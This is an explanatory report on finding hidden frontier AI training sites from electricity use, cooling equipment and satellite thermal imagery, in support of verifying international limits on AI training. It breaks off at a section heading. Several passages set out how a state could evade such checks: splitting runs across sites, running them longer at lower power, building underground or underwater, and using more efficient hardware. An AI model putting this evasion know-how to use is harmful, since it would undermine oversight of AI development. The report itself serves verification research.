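# Energy, heat and facility signatures as indicators of frontier AI training on any hardware

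## What gives a large AI training site away, and why the chip may not matter

A facility signature is anything observable from outside that indicates a large computing site, such as its heat, cooling units, substation or earlier construction work. Researchers who study international limits on AI have proposed using these signs to find undeclared sites, much as states use satellite photographs to look for undeclared nuclear plants. They had in mind the digital chips that almost all AI developers now rely on. Engineers are also working on computers that calculate with light, analog currents or superconducting circuits, in the hope of doing the same work with far less electricity. A site full of such machines might train a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) while looking like an ordinary commercial building from outside, or it might still need a substation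 and many chillers.

### Training runs and the buildings that hold them

A training run is the continuous computation that produces one AI model from data. The model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, which the computer adjusts repeatedly until the model's outputs fit the data better. Most of the work is multiplication and addition, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). The total for a run is its training compute, and FLOP per second measures the machine's speed. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts the training compute of Grok 4, a model from xAI, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take a 2024 iPad Pro some 400,000 years. The training compute of frontier models has grown about fivefold a year.

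To finish training in months, a developer has to run many chips at once. xAI used roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, and is the usual unit for comparing sites with different hardware. Chips that work on the same model constantly exchange intermediate results, so engineers pack them close together. One standard Nvidia cabinet, a little over two metres tall and half a square metre in cross-section, holds 72 chips and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a cabinet in a data centre without AI. A site with thousands of these cabinets is very conspicuous. At full size, OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, needs roughly one gigawatt of electricity, about as much as Seattle uses on average. The campus covers 875 acres, and some 3,000 workers were on the site in July 2025.

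This concentration is convenient but not necessary. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that Google trained its early Gemini models across several data centres. They imagine a forbidden run on 100,000 H100s split among 20 sites of 5,000 chips each, and judge that even a 30% cost penalty would not deter a state. Epoch AI expected single-site training to stay the norm for about two years, since the largest sites were growing fast enough to hold the largest runs. That forecast concerns companies that are not trying to hide their training. A split run draws at least as much power in total, but each site's share is much harder to notice.

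### Why a government might look for such sites

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) was signed in July 2026 by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, according to the statement's own page, including the chief executive of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They asked the US government to support international work on technical and institutional tools to "deliberately pace the frontier" of AI development as AI systems take over more of it. Their reason was that no company or country wants to slow down alone. The statement does not specify the tools or discuss data centres. But any agreement to slow down would face the same competitive pressure, and a government that suspects its rival of cheating has little reason to hold back. This is why there is interest in verification, meaning ways to check that the other side keeps to the rules.

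*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s would have to be kept in a monitored facility. These limits would do little if a party could keep a second site secret, and such a site could exceed the training limit quickly. According to the draft, 10,000 H100-equivalents would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over a day, 1,000 in twelve days, and 100 in about four months.

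*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides enforcement into three tasks: stopping misuse of chips that inspectors already watch, steering newly made chips into watched facilities, and finding hidden capacity. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the third to fail first as the compute needed for a violation shrinks, because the other two involve chips already on record. They estimate that on the order of a million of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips produced would remain unaccounted for even after a serious effort to trace their owners.

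### The argument from heat

Facility signatures should survive a change of hardware, because what a computer is made of does not matter to an observer looking for its heat. We can call this argument substrate independence.

Any computer that works at a useful speed draws energy. A data centre stores almost none of that energy, and the signals leaving through its optical cables carry away a negligible share. By conservation of energy, a site that steadily draws 50 megawatts (MW) of electricity therefore gives off very nearly 50 MW of heat. One modern AI cabinet gives off 100 kilowatts, enough to warm a tonne of steel by about 13 °C a minute, so without cooling the equipment would soon shut down or fail. The operator has to move the heat into the air, water or ground, and more heat requires more cooling equipment. This applies to optical processors as much as to GPUs, because none of it depends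 on transistors.

This is sound physics, and it means that running an exotic machine "cold" would not hide its heat. A superconducting processor operates close to absolute zero, but its refrigerator expels the processor's heat at room temperature, along with the heat from all the electricity the refrigerator itself uses.

What the argument lacks is a quantity. A treaty limits FLOP, an observer sees megawatts, and the exchange rate between them is the efficiency of the hardware. Thermodynamics does set a minimum for conventional computing, but an absurdly low one. In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information at room temperature releases at least about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Suppose, generously, that each FLOP erases a thousand bits. A run the size of Grok 4's then has to release

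5 × 10²⁶ × 10³ × 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ ≈ 1.4 × 10⁹ joules,

which over 100 days averages out at about 170 watts, less than two old-fashioned 100-watt light bulbs. For comparison, Scher and colleagues give the power of one H100 as 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw 70 MW before anyone counts the rest of the servers or the cooling. Nobody knows how to build a practical computer anywhere near Landauer's limit (and a machine that avoided erasing information could in principle go below it). But the room between 170 watts and 70 MW is enormous, and only engineering decides where in it a given machine falls.

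The argument establishes that there will be heat, but not that there will be enough to notice. Each detection method has a detection floor, the facility power below which it no longer finds sites reliably. For satellite images, the best public estimate is around 10 MW. Facility power is everything the site draws, including cooling and losses in the power supply. New hardware defeats a method if and only if it brings the whole site below that method's floor.

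For the same reason, a processor's efficiency alone doesn't determine how much power a training site draws. Suppose a new processor uses a hundredth of the energy an H100 needs for the same computation. Its chip-level multiplier is then 100. The facility-level multiplier is how many times less power the whole site draws for the same training run. An observer outside the fence sees only the effect of this facility-level multiplier. The two multipliers can differ greatly, because memory, networking, power supplies and cooling do not become a hundred times more efficient just because the processor has.

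Some of the verification literature overlooks how much the compute behind a given power draw depends on the hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten describe their analysis as independent of the type of AI chip, yet they measure facilities in H100-equivalents and equate 10,000 of these with 10 MW. That conversion doesn't hold for other hardware. If a facility were ten times more energy-efficient overall, 10 MW would support 100,000 H100-equivalents, and the largest site that could escape notice would have ten times the compute. Ordinary chips are also becoming more efficient, though more slowly. Scher and Thiergart cite an improvement of about 1.6 times a year in performance per watt, which cuts the power needed for a fixed amount of compute per second to a tenth in roughly five years. Frontier runs have grown faster than that, so they have become more visible. But under a treaty with a fixed FLOP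 limit, the smallest run that breaks the limit gets easier to hide each year.

### The hardware at issue

Graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar digital chips, such as Google's TPUs, represent numbers as zeros and ones and calculate by switching transistors between two voltages. Thousands of arithmetic units work in parallel, which suits the large matrix multiplications that make up most of the computation in a training run. Much of the electricity goes into moving numbers between memory and these units rather than doing the arithmetic.

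Photonic processors multiply with light. A laser supplies the beam, and small modulators set its brightness or phase to represent numbers. The light then passes through a network of optical channels, and detectors read the result. The multiplication can use very little energy. But light is hard to store, so memory and most other steps remain electronic. The machine therefore needs data converters to turn digital numbers into analog signals (DACs) and back (ADCs).

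Analog electronic processors typically store each weight as the electrical conductance G of a memory cell. A voltage V across the cell drives a current I = GV, so the cell multiplies the voltage by the weight, and the currents from many cells add up on a shared wire. An array of cells performs many multiplications and additions at once, in the same place it stores the weights, which avoids much of the traffic to and from memory. However, these designs have electrical noise and limited precision, and they also need data converters.

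Superconducting computers use circuits made of materials that lose all electrical resistance when very cold, usually at about 4 degrees above absolute zero. Their switches, called Josephson junctions, can flip using far less energy than a transistor. The machines discussed here do ordinary digital logic and are not quantum computers, although some quantum computers use related circuits. Superconducting computers need a refrigeration plant, whose electricity use is measured by its cryogenic specific power, the watts of wall electricity needed to remove one watt of heat at the cold temperature.

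### What the verification proposals ask of facility detection

Most verification schemes include some search for facilities, but few rely heavily on it. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, six include satellite surveillance and five include monitoring of power consumption.

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) give energy and heat signatures their most prominent treatment, in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*. Two of the paper's ten methods look for a site's physical traces. Remote sensing means searching visible and infrared images for specialised cooling units and waste heat. Energy monitoring means reading power consumption from grid data, obtained by espionage if necessary, or from measuring devices. They class both as "national technical means", whose main attraction is that a government can use them without the suspected country's consent.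 They also suggest estimating a site's FLOP from its energy use, but warn that such a coarse measurement may catch only large violations. This estimate has the same gap as the heat argument, because it depends on how much computation the hardware does per unit of energy. If an analyst assumed GPUs and the site had a facility-level multiplier of ten, the estimate would be too low by a factor of ten. As ways to evade detection, they list building underground, pumping heat into a large body of water, and placing the data centre inside a power plant.

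Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than buildings. A site with 5,000 H100s draws about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and they consider that too little to reveal a secret data centre. Searching for large electricity users also turns up data centres that aren't used for AI. At the time of their report, more than 80% of data-centre power served other purposes. They consider chips easier to track because fewer than 20 factories could make them. They still want governments to monitor data-centre construction as a second, less reliable check.

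In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues propose a verification scheme with six largely independent layers: security features inside chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors attached to the hardware, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. They place satellite and aerial images outside these layers, among 15 supplementary mechanisms that they consider too narrow or too easy to get around. They think the images could still help indirectly, because a state that hides a data centre under water to escape satellites may have to hire one of the few companies with experience of building there, and every outsider on the project is a possible informant. They also rejected tracking electricity instead of chips, mainly because electricity has so many other uses.

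For checking on another country, Scher and colleagues rate satellite and aerial surveillance as very useful for sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, somewhat useful at 1,000, and of no use at 100. They consider power monitoring useful only at 10,000 and above. Supply-chain records and inspections have to cover the smaller sites.

It makes sense to prioritize chip tracking over the search for buildings as long as the chips are conventional. Chip tracking works because only a few companies supply key parts of the production process. Koopmanschap and Barten note that one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, that three firms make high-bandwidth memory, and that TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips. A photonic, analog or superconducting processor might come from a plant with older equipment that no inspector monitors. The same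 paper limits the search for hidden sites to the start of an agreement, on the condition that every new chip afterwards enters a monitored channel. Processors from unmonitored plants would break that condition. Governments would then have to keep searching for sites for as long as the agreement lasted. They would depend more on this search than they would with conventional chips, even though more efficient hardware could make the sites harder to find.

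## How training compute becomes facility power

Converting training compute into facility power requires the length of the run, each chip's rated speed, the share of that speed it achieves, and the whole site's power draw per chip. At least approximate values for all four are public for the chips that AI developers use now.

### The formula

Start with a single chip. Its maker rates it at R FLOP per second. A training run achieves only a share U of that speed, the utilisation, because the chip spends much of its time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Over a run of T seconds the chip completes T × U × R FLOP, so a run with training compute C needs

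N = C ÷ (T × U × R) chips.

Now let w be the watts the site draws per chip, counting the chip itself and its share of everything else in the building. Facility power is then

P = N × w = C ÷ (T × U × R) × w.

The hardware enters this formula only through the ratio w ÷ (U × R), which is the energy the site uses for each useful FLOP. Multiplying that energy by the training compute C gives the electricity for the whole run, and dividing by the duration T gives the power. An optical or superconducting machine would have its own speed, utilisation and overheads, but its facility-level multiplier is still the old site's energy per useful FLOP divided by the new site's. On any hardware, doubling the length of a run halves the power it needs and leaves the total energy unchanged.

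### One hundred days on H100s

The H100 is a good baseline because many people have published figures for it. Nvidia rates it at about 0.99 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at 16-bit precision. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) with Epoch AI, gives 30–40% as typical utilisation, so 35% is a fair middle value. However, Patel and Nishball (2025), in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, found that better software alone raised utilisation on a cluster of 128 H100s from 34% to 54% during 2024. A 100-day training run is close to recent practice, since OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 for 90 to 100 days and Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model for 90.

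The last input, 1,500 watts per chip, is more than twice the H100's rating of 700 watts. Epoch AI's *Estimation* multiplies the chip's power by 1.82 to cover the rest of the server, the network and the storage, giving an IT power of 1,274 watts. The next factor, power usage effectiveness (PUE), accounts for cooling and losses in the power supply. It is the facility's energy divided by its IT energy. With a PUE of 1.14, an average for specialised AI sites, the total is 1,452 watts per chip. At a less efficient site with a PUE of 1.4, it would be nearly 1,800.

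In 100 days, or 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds, one H100 completes

8.64 × 10⁶ × 0.35 × 0.99 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 3.0 × 10²¹ FLOP.

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP therefore takes about 33,000 chips and 50 MW. The other rows follow in proportion.

| Training compute (FLOP) | H100s for 100 days | Facility power | Electricity for the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 330 | 0.5 MW | 1.2 GWh |
| 10²⁵ | 3,300 | 5 MW | 12 GWh |
| 10²⁶ | 33,000 | 50 MW | 120 GWh |
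| 10²⁷ | 330,000 | 500 MW | 1,200 GWh |

The top row is the training limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty. Half a megawatt is about what 400 American homes use on average.

The power for a 10²⁶ run would be 58 MW at 30% utilisation and about 32 MW at 54%. Lengthening the run can reduce power by more than that. A developer willing to wait 300 days needs only 17 MW. Commercial developers have good reason not to wait so long. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile, because a rival can start later with better chips and algorithms and still finish with a better model. Frontier runs have been getting longer by a factor of about 1.4 a year and should reach that limit around 2027. Because the limit comes from competition, a state hiding a run from inspectors might well accept the delay, particularly if a treaty has slowed its rivals.

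### Checking the result against real runs

xAI's Grok 3 is the best-documented large run on H100s. EPRI puts its training compute at roughly 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. xAI used at least 100,000 H100s in its Memphis data centre, which had a peak capacity of around 150 MW, and may have trained for about 120 days. With that compute and that duration, and the other inputs as before, the formula gives 111,000 chips and 167 MW. Both figures are 11% too high. A utilisation of 39% would close the gap, and that is still within the usual range.

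This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Outside estimates of training compute often start from the number of chips and the length of the run, and when they do, both sides of the comparison rest on the same assumptions. Also, 150 MW divided by 100,000 chips is exactly 1,500 watts per chip, the same as the baseline.

Llama 3 405B is a smaller but more independent case, because its compute can be calculated from the model rather than the hardware. Meta trained its 405 billion weights on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). A standard rule of thumb is six FLOP per weight per token, which gives 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. For a 90-day run, the formula gives 13,500 H100s, but Meta used about 16,000. Patel and Nishball note that Meta reported 41% utilisation for the main part of training. Average utilisation over 16,000 chips and the full 90 days is only 30%. Interruptions, or stages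 that used fewer chips, would explain the difference. U in the formula has to include this lost time, so benchmark figures for utilisation are somewhat too high.

Another check compares energy per FLOP. Patel and Nishball estimate that training the same model on 2,304 H100s at 54% utilisation takes 8.8 joules per token at the electricity meter. That is 3.6 × 10⁻¹² joules per FLOP, compared with 4.3 × 10⁻¹² for the baseline. All three checks come within about 20% of the formula, which is close enough here because the plausible range of run lengths alone changes the answer by a factor of two or three.

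### The same run on a 2026 chip

The H100 went into production in 2022. Many of the large sites of 2026 use Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, often in the GB200 version. Each GB200 chip draws 1,200 watts. DataCrunch, a cloud provider, lists the chip's speed as 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers and 5 × 10¹⁵ with 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses a factor of 1.74 for servers and networking and a peak PUE of 1.2 at the largest cloud companies. Multiplying the chip's 1,200 watts by both factors gives about 2,500 watts per chip for the whole site.

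At 16 bits and the same 35% utilisation, a 10²⁶ run now takes 33 MW. Epoch AI believes that most frontier training runs have moved to 8-bit numbers, which double the chip's rated speed but don't quite double its useful speed, because utilisation falls. On H100s, Patel and Nishball measured about 43% utilisation at 8 bits and 54% at 16 bits. Lowering the baseline's 35% in the same proportion gives 28%, and the run then takes 21 MW.

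| Hardware and number format | Useful FLOP per second per chip | Facility watts per chip | Joules per useful FLOP | Power for 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 0.35 × 10¹⁵ | 1,500 | 4.3 × 10⁻¹² | 50 MW |
| GB200, 16-bit | 0.88 × 10¹⁵ | 2,500 | 2.9 × 10⁻¹² | 33 MW |
| GB200, 8-bit | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ | 2,500 | 1.8 × 10⁻¹² | 21 MW |

Ordinary digital hardware has thus already achieved a facility-level multiplier of about 2.4 since the H100. Slightly more than half of that (on a logarithmic scale) comes from the number format rather than the chip. The format matters for a treaty because a limit in FLOP normally counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one. It also explains why the draft treaty's timings look faster than those in the table above. In the draft, 10,000 H100-equivalents reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over a day, so each must complete nearly 10¹⁵ useful FLOP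 per second. An H100 can do that only with 8-bit numbers and about 50% utilisation.

Chip makers can claim much larger efficiency gains than this table shows. According to EPRI, Nvidia has advertised the B200, another Blackwell chip, as 25 times more efficient than the H100 for certain kinds of inference (running a finished model). EPRI considers peak speed per watt the right comparison for large training runs, and the B200 is 1.6 times more efficient by that measure.

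Some stages of training run well below 35% utilisation, which raises the power needed per FLOP. In reinforcement learning, a model generates its own attempts at a task and learns from how well they succeed, and generating text uses much less of the chips' arithmetic capacity. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume 5–20% utilisation for this stage in the main text and as little as 1–10% in the appendix. At 10%, the H100 baseline for 10²⁶ FLOP would be 175 MW. The chips may draw somewhat less than full power while they wait, but the site still has to house, supply and cool three and a half times as many as at 35%.

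### Why power keeps growing

EPRI and Epoch AI apply the same formula to growth rates:

power growth = compute growth ÷ (duration growth × efficiency growth).

Training compute is growing fourfold a year, while runs are getting 26% longer and hardware 40% more efficient, so power should grow by 4 ÷ (1.26 × 1.4) ≈ 2.3 times a year. The observed growth for frontier runs from 2018 to 2025 was 2.2 times a year. Similarly, Grok 3 took about 20 times as much compute as GPT-4, but its cluster's power was only about seven times as high, at 150 MW compared with 22 MW. Grok 3's longer run accounts for a factor of roughly 1.3 of the difference, and better hardware and better use of it account for the remaining factor of 2.3 or so.

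EPRI assumes that through 2030 training compute grows 4.2 times a year and efficiency improves 33–52% a year. The lower efficiency figure is the average of two historical trends, 26% for a broad set of graphics processors and 40% for leading AI chips. The higher figure adds a single doubling, spread over five years, from the move to 8-bit numbers. EPRI expects growth in run duration to slow to 10–20% a year, since runs already last more than 100 days. It forecasts that power will grow 2.2 to 2.9 times a year, faster than the historical trend, mainly because run duration will grow more slowly. The largest single run would go from drawing about 100 MW in early 2025 to 1–2 GW by 2028 and more than 4 GW by 2030, with 16 GW at the top of the range.

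The high efficiency figure now deserves some caution. If most developers have already switched to 8 bits, most of that doubling has happened, and it won't happen again unless they move to even shorter number formats.

EPRI also warns that the growth rates aren't independent. A breakthrough in efficiency could lead developers to train larger models instead of using less power, especially if electricity is limiting them. A company that openly adopted an unconventional processor ten times as efficient might well fill the same gigawatt site with it and train a model with ten times the compute, so the site would look no smaller from outside. Only an owner who holds compute roughly constant, such as somebody hiding a run just above a treaty limit, would use the gain to cut power.

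### The largest sites in late 2026

The newest figures are for whole sites, not individual training runs. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's (formerly xAI's) Colossus 2 in Memphis, has 1,246 MW of IT power and computing capacity equivalent to 1.475 million H100s. At the peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4 that Epoch AI normally assumes, the whole facility could draw 1.5 to 1.7 GW. The ranking changes quickly, and Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), from 6 November, still listed Colossus 2 second at 946 MW, behind the 1,037 MW of New Carlisle, an Amazon campus in Indiana that serves Anthropic. Epoch AI expects about 80% of these estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

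Since mid-2024, the record for IT power at one site has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, while Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months. Power has therefore grown about 2.3 times a year and compute about 3.3 times, which implies an efficiency gain of roughly 40% a year, within the range EPRI assumed.

A gigawatt-scale run is therefore possible at a single site well before 2028. Developers disclose little about their recent runs, so it is hard to tell whether anyone has carried one out. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) puts recent frontier training at around 10²⁶ FLOP, and Epoch AI has listed Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶, as the largest known run. A run of that size would need only about 100 MW on GB200 chips with 8-bit numbers. If compute had kept growing by a factor of 4.2 a year since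 the release of Grok 3 in February 2025, the largest run would by now be around 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP and would need about 1.1 GW. Colossus 2 is large enough for that, but its size is weak evidence that its owner has used all of it for one model.

Construction already under way fits the lower half of the forecast. Epoch AI expects the largest planned site, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, to reach 2,263 MW of IT power in 2028. A run of 4 GW or more would probably have to combine several sites. Ostrovsky notes that training could need 10 GW by the end of the decade, while the largest American power plant generates about 7 GW.

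The list of large sites also shows that power is a poor measure of compute, even among digital chips of the same period. New Carlisle has about 26% more IT power than OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene (1,037 MW against 824 MW) but about 20% less computing capacity (818,000 H100-equivalents against 1,019,000).

### Capacity and average draw

The megawatt figures in this section are capacities, meaning the power a site must be able to supply at peak demand. Average draw is lower, typically 60–80% of capacity according to Epoch AI, because of idle time and maintenance.

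Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, model the servers in more detail. They assume that training servers compute 80% of the time, and that an idle AI server still draws 20% of its rated power. Even if a busy server drew its full rating, the average would be

0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 20% = 84%

of rated power. Smith and colleagues call the 80% "utilization", but it is a different quantity from the U in the power formula. A chip can be busy all day, and draw close to its maximum power, while it achieves only 35% of its rated FLOP per second. Low utilisation in the formula's sense therefore saves little electricity.

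The grid connection is larger still. Smith and colleagues estimate that data centres use only about half of the connection capacity they request, because owners want spare equipment and room for maintenance. A site that averages 50 MW might have a peak capacity of 63 to 83 MW and a grid connection of about 100 MW. Engineers size chillers, transformers and substations for the peak, so this equipment indicates peak capacity, while waste heat and metered consumption indicate the actual draw. An observer who estimates power from the number of cooling units and treats it as the average will overestimate the site's electricity use by between a quarter and two thirds.

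### The final run and the experiments before it

The formula covers only the run that produces the finished model. Before that run, a developer trains many smaller models to find out which ideas work, generates artificial training data, and abandons some models. Denain and Wu calculate that final runs made up 9.6% of spending on research and development computing at OpenAI in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. OpenAI spent roughly $500 million out of $5 billion on final runs.

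Denain and Wu caution that these are shares of spending, not of FLOP, since experiments use chips less efficiently than a final run does. Spending is the more useful measure for estimating power because it roughly follows the number of chips and how long the developer has them, and an underused chip still uses space, electricity and cooling. If the final run is a tenth of the total, a developer that trains a 10²⁶ model on the H100 baseline needs ten times 120 GWh, or 1,200 GWh. Spread evenly over a year, that is about 137 MW, compared with 50 MW for the final run alone.

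The experiments don't have to happen in the same building or under the same secrecy. Many are small enough to run at scattered sites or to stay below a treaty's limit for a single run. A developer that follows others can also skip some experiments by copying methods that already work. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea but Z.ai's doesn't, so Denain and Wu treat the evidence as inconclusive. For a covert project, 50 MW is the safer estimate of the power needed at one site or a few closely linked sites.

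The final training run may not stand out in the power draw of an openly operated site. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest site of late 2025 could complete that many such runs every month. EPRI reports that owners rarely let such expensive chips sit idle and move them to other work when a run ends, so power draw stays fairly continuous from one model to the next.

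## Cooling equipment and waste heat

The machines that release a training site's heat usually stand outdoors, where a satellite can photograph them. An analyst can count their fans to estimate how much heat the site can release. A thermal camera can show whether the machines are warm and therefore running, which a photograph can't.

### From the chip to the outside air

In older servers, fans blow air across metal fins on each chip, and the warmed air passes over coils carrying cold water elsewhere in the hall. Air cooling becomes impractical in a modern AI cabinet, because removing 100 kilowatts with air that warms by 12 °C takes about 7 cubic metres of air a second, while water that warms by the same amount removes it with 2 litres a second. Engineers therefore attach a cold plate, a metal block with water channels inside, to each of the hottest chips. Pumps send the warmed water to a heat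 exchanger, which passes the heat to a second water loop that runs out of the building.

Operators have three main ways to release the heat outdoors. In a dry cooler, fans blow outside air across pipes of warm water. It needs little electricity but can't cool the water below the temperature of the air. An air-cooled chiller adds a refrigeration circuit, so it can supply colder water, but on a hot day its compressors use roughly one watt of electricity for every three or four watts of heat they remove. A cooling tower evaporates a little of the water into a stream of air. Evaporation absorbs a lot of heat, so towers can be compact, though they consume water. Many sites pair them with water-cooled chillers.

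Cooling towers are the easiest cooling equipment to recognise from above. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, they stand in square or rectangular clusters with large round fan openings, and images with 50-centimetre pixels are generally sharp enough to identify them. Air-cooled chillers look like boxes or shipping containers with a grid of much smaller fans on top, which are distinct only in images sharper than 30 centimetres per pixel. At the Stargate campus in Abilene, Epoch AI identified rows of chillers with 24 fans each. Dry coolers look much the same because they are also long boxes with rows of fans. Water-cooled chillers are usually indoors, so satellite images show only the towers that serve them. Backup generators also form rows of boxes beside the building, but without fans.

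Removing the 50 MW of heat from a 10²⁶ FLOP run on H100s with air alone would take roughly 600 typical chiller fans, or about 25 chillers like those in Abilene. Air-cooled equipment at data centres around Phoenix blows out air 8 to 14 °C warmer than its surroundings, according to *Turning down the heat from data centers* (ASU News, 2026). If the air warms by 11 °C, removing 50 MW takes about 3,800 cubic metres of air a second. A typical chiller fan is a little under a metre across and moves about 6 cubic metres a second. A site that used evaporative cooling could need only four very large fans.

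### Estimating power from fans

Epoch AI has turned this kind of reasoning into a model. The analyst first identifies the type of cooling, then counts the units and measures what is visible: the number of fans, their diameter and the floor area of each unit. Epoch AI has worked out how these features relate to cooling capacity from the specifications of hundreds of products, with separate models for air-cooled chillers and cooling towers. Two formulas then give the power:

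IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead, the ratio of cooling capacity to IT power, allows for heat from sources other than the computers, such as power supplies and lighting. Peak PUE is the facility's maximum power divided by its maximum IT power. It is slightly higher than the annual average PUE because cooling uses the most power on hot days. Total cooling capacity should be between IT power and facility power, so the overhead should be between 1 and the peak PUE.

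A Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, is Epoch AI's worked example. It has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gives a total capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower. A permit document lists the towers' nominal water flow as 144,480 gallons (about 547,000 litres) per minute. By industry convention, three gallons per minute make one "cooling tower ton", which stands for 4,396 watts of heat. The permit figure therefore corresponds to

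144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 211.7 MW,

within 1% of the estimate from the image.

This is good evidence of the towers' size but weaker evidence of the building's power. The convention assumes that water cools by 10 °F (5.6 °C) in the tower. If it cools by half as much, the same flow carries half the heat. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists only 79 MW of IT power for each building, while putting 210.5 MW into the first formula with an overhead of 1.1 gives 191 MW, 2.4 times as much. The record doesn't explain the gap, but Google may have installed spare towers, sized them for the most humid days of the year, or chosen a high water flow with a small temperature drop. An analyst could therefore estimate the cooling capacity almost perfectly and still overestimate the site's power by more than a factor of two.

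### How far off the estimates are

The product specifications allow for large errors. Epoch AI notes that a unit's real capacity can be twice or half what the model predicts, depending on operating conditions. The model has done better than that in checks so far. It was almost exactly right in the two cases where Epoch AI obtained the true cooling capacity, and it gave between 77% and 118% of other reference values, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips. However, Epoch AI had partly tuned the model on the same reference data, so errors at new sites are probably larger. A safer guide is Epoch AI's expectation that 80% of its estimates will be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. By that measure, a site estimated to have 50 MW of IT power has about an 80% chance of having between 36 and 70 MW.

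Other evidence can narrow the range. For Abilene, Epoch AI compared six estimates of facility power per building, based variously on cooling equipment, chips and direct reports. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

The worst errors come from mistaking one kind of equipment for another. When Epoch AI applied its cooling-tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the result was 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. The site actually uses air-cooled condensers, which, unlike cooling towers, don't evaporate water. A 5.5-metre fan that blows air out at 10 metres a second, 11 °C warmer than it came in, removes about 3 MW of heat. The tower model's figure for a fan of that size in Omaha is 15 MW. Confusing dry equipment with wet can therefore make an estimate wrong by a factor of about five in either direction.

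The standard data centre of Amazon's cloud division, AWS, has no obvious cooling fans outside to count. Epoch AI leaves these buildings out of its cooling model because their equipment is hard to analyse from directly above. Yet each can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips, Amazon's own AI processors, which probably draw tens of megawatts. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as cabinets grow denser.

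### What a thermal camera measures

Warmer surfaces give off more infrared radiation, which thermal satellites measure and software converts into a temperature. Scher and Thiergart suggest looking for buildings that stay within a narrow temperature range throughout the day, because a data center's chips and cooling run constantly. An ordinary roof warms in the sun and cools after dark, so the difference between the two should be clearest shortly before dawn.

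*Recasting AI Data Centers as Engines for Carbon Removal* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the waste heat as low-grade, needing heat pumps to make it useful for capturing carbon dioxide. Thermal satellite cameras also miss most of this heat, because air is almost transparent at the wavelengths they use. They record the temperature of the metal, not of the warm air blowing out. For example, a chiller whose top covers 30 square metres and is 10 °C warmer than its surroundings would radiate about 2 extra kilowatts while its fans blow out about 2 MW, so the camera would pick up roughly a thousandth of the heat. The heat from cooling towers is harder still to estimate, because much of it leaves in water vapour without raising the temperature much. A warm chiller is strong evidence that it is running, but an analyst can't easily work out from its temperature how many megawatts of heat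 it is removing.

Resolution determines whether the chiller shows up in a thermal image. The American Landsat satellites, whose images are free, record heat in pixels 100 metres across. (Landsat maps often have 30-metre pixels, but these are resampled and contain no extra detail.) A 100-metre pixel covers 10,000 square metres, so our chiller would raise its average temperature by 0.03 °C, and 25 such chillers would raise it by only 0.75 °C. For comparison, *Thermal amplification by large-footprint buildings in cold-climate cities* puts the typical bias of Landsat temperature readings at up to 1 °C. The British company SatVu sells thermal images with 3.5-metre pixels, and the chiller would fill two or three of those.

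Landsat's timing is also a problem. The satellites together cover all land every eight days, according to the US Geological Survey (USGS), but their daytime passes come in mid-morning, when the sun is already warming roofs. Clouds block the view, and even thin cirrus distorts the readings. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) advertises monitoring regardless of weather, but thick cloud also blocks the mid-wave infrared that SatVu's cameras record. The same text gives the size of one image as 16 square kilometres, so covering China once would take about 600,000 images. Sharp thermal images are therefore practical for checking a site already identified, but much less so for searching a country.

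### The Rockdale image

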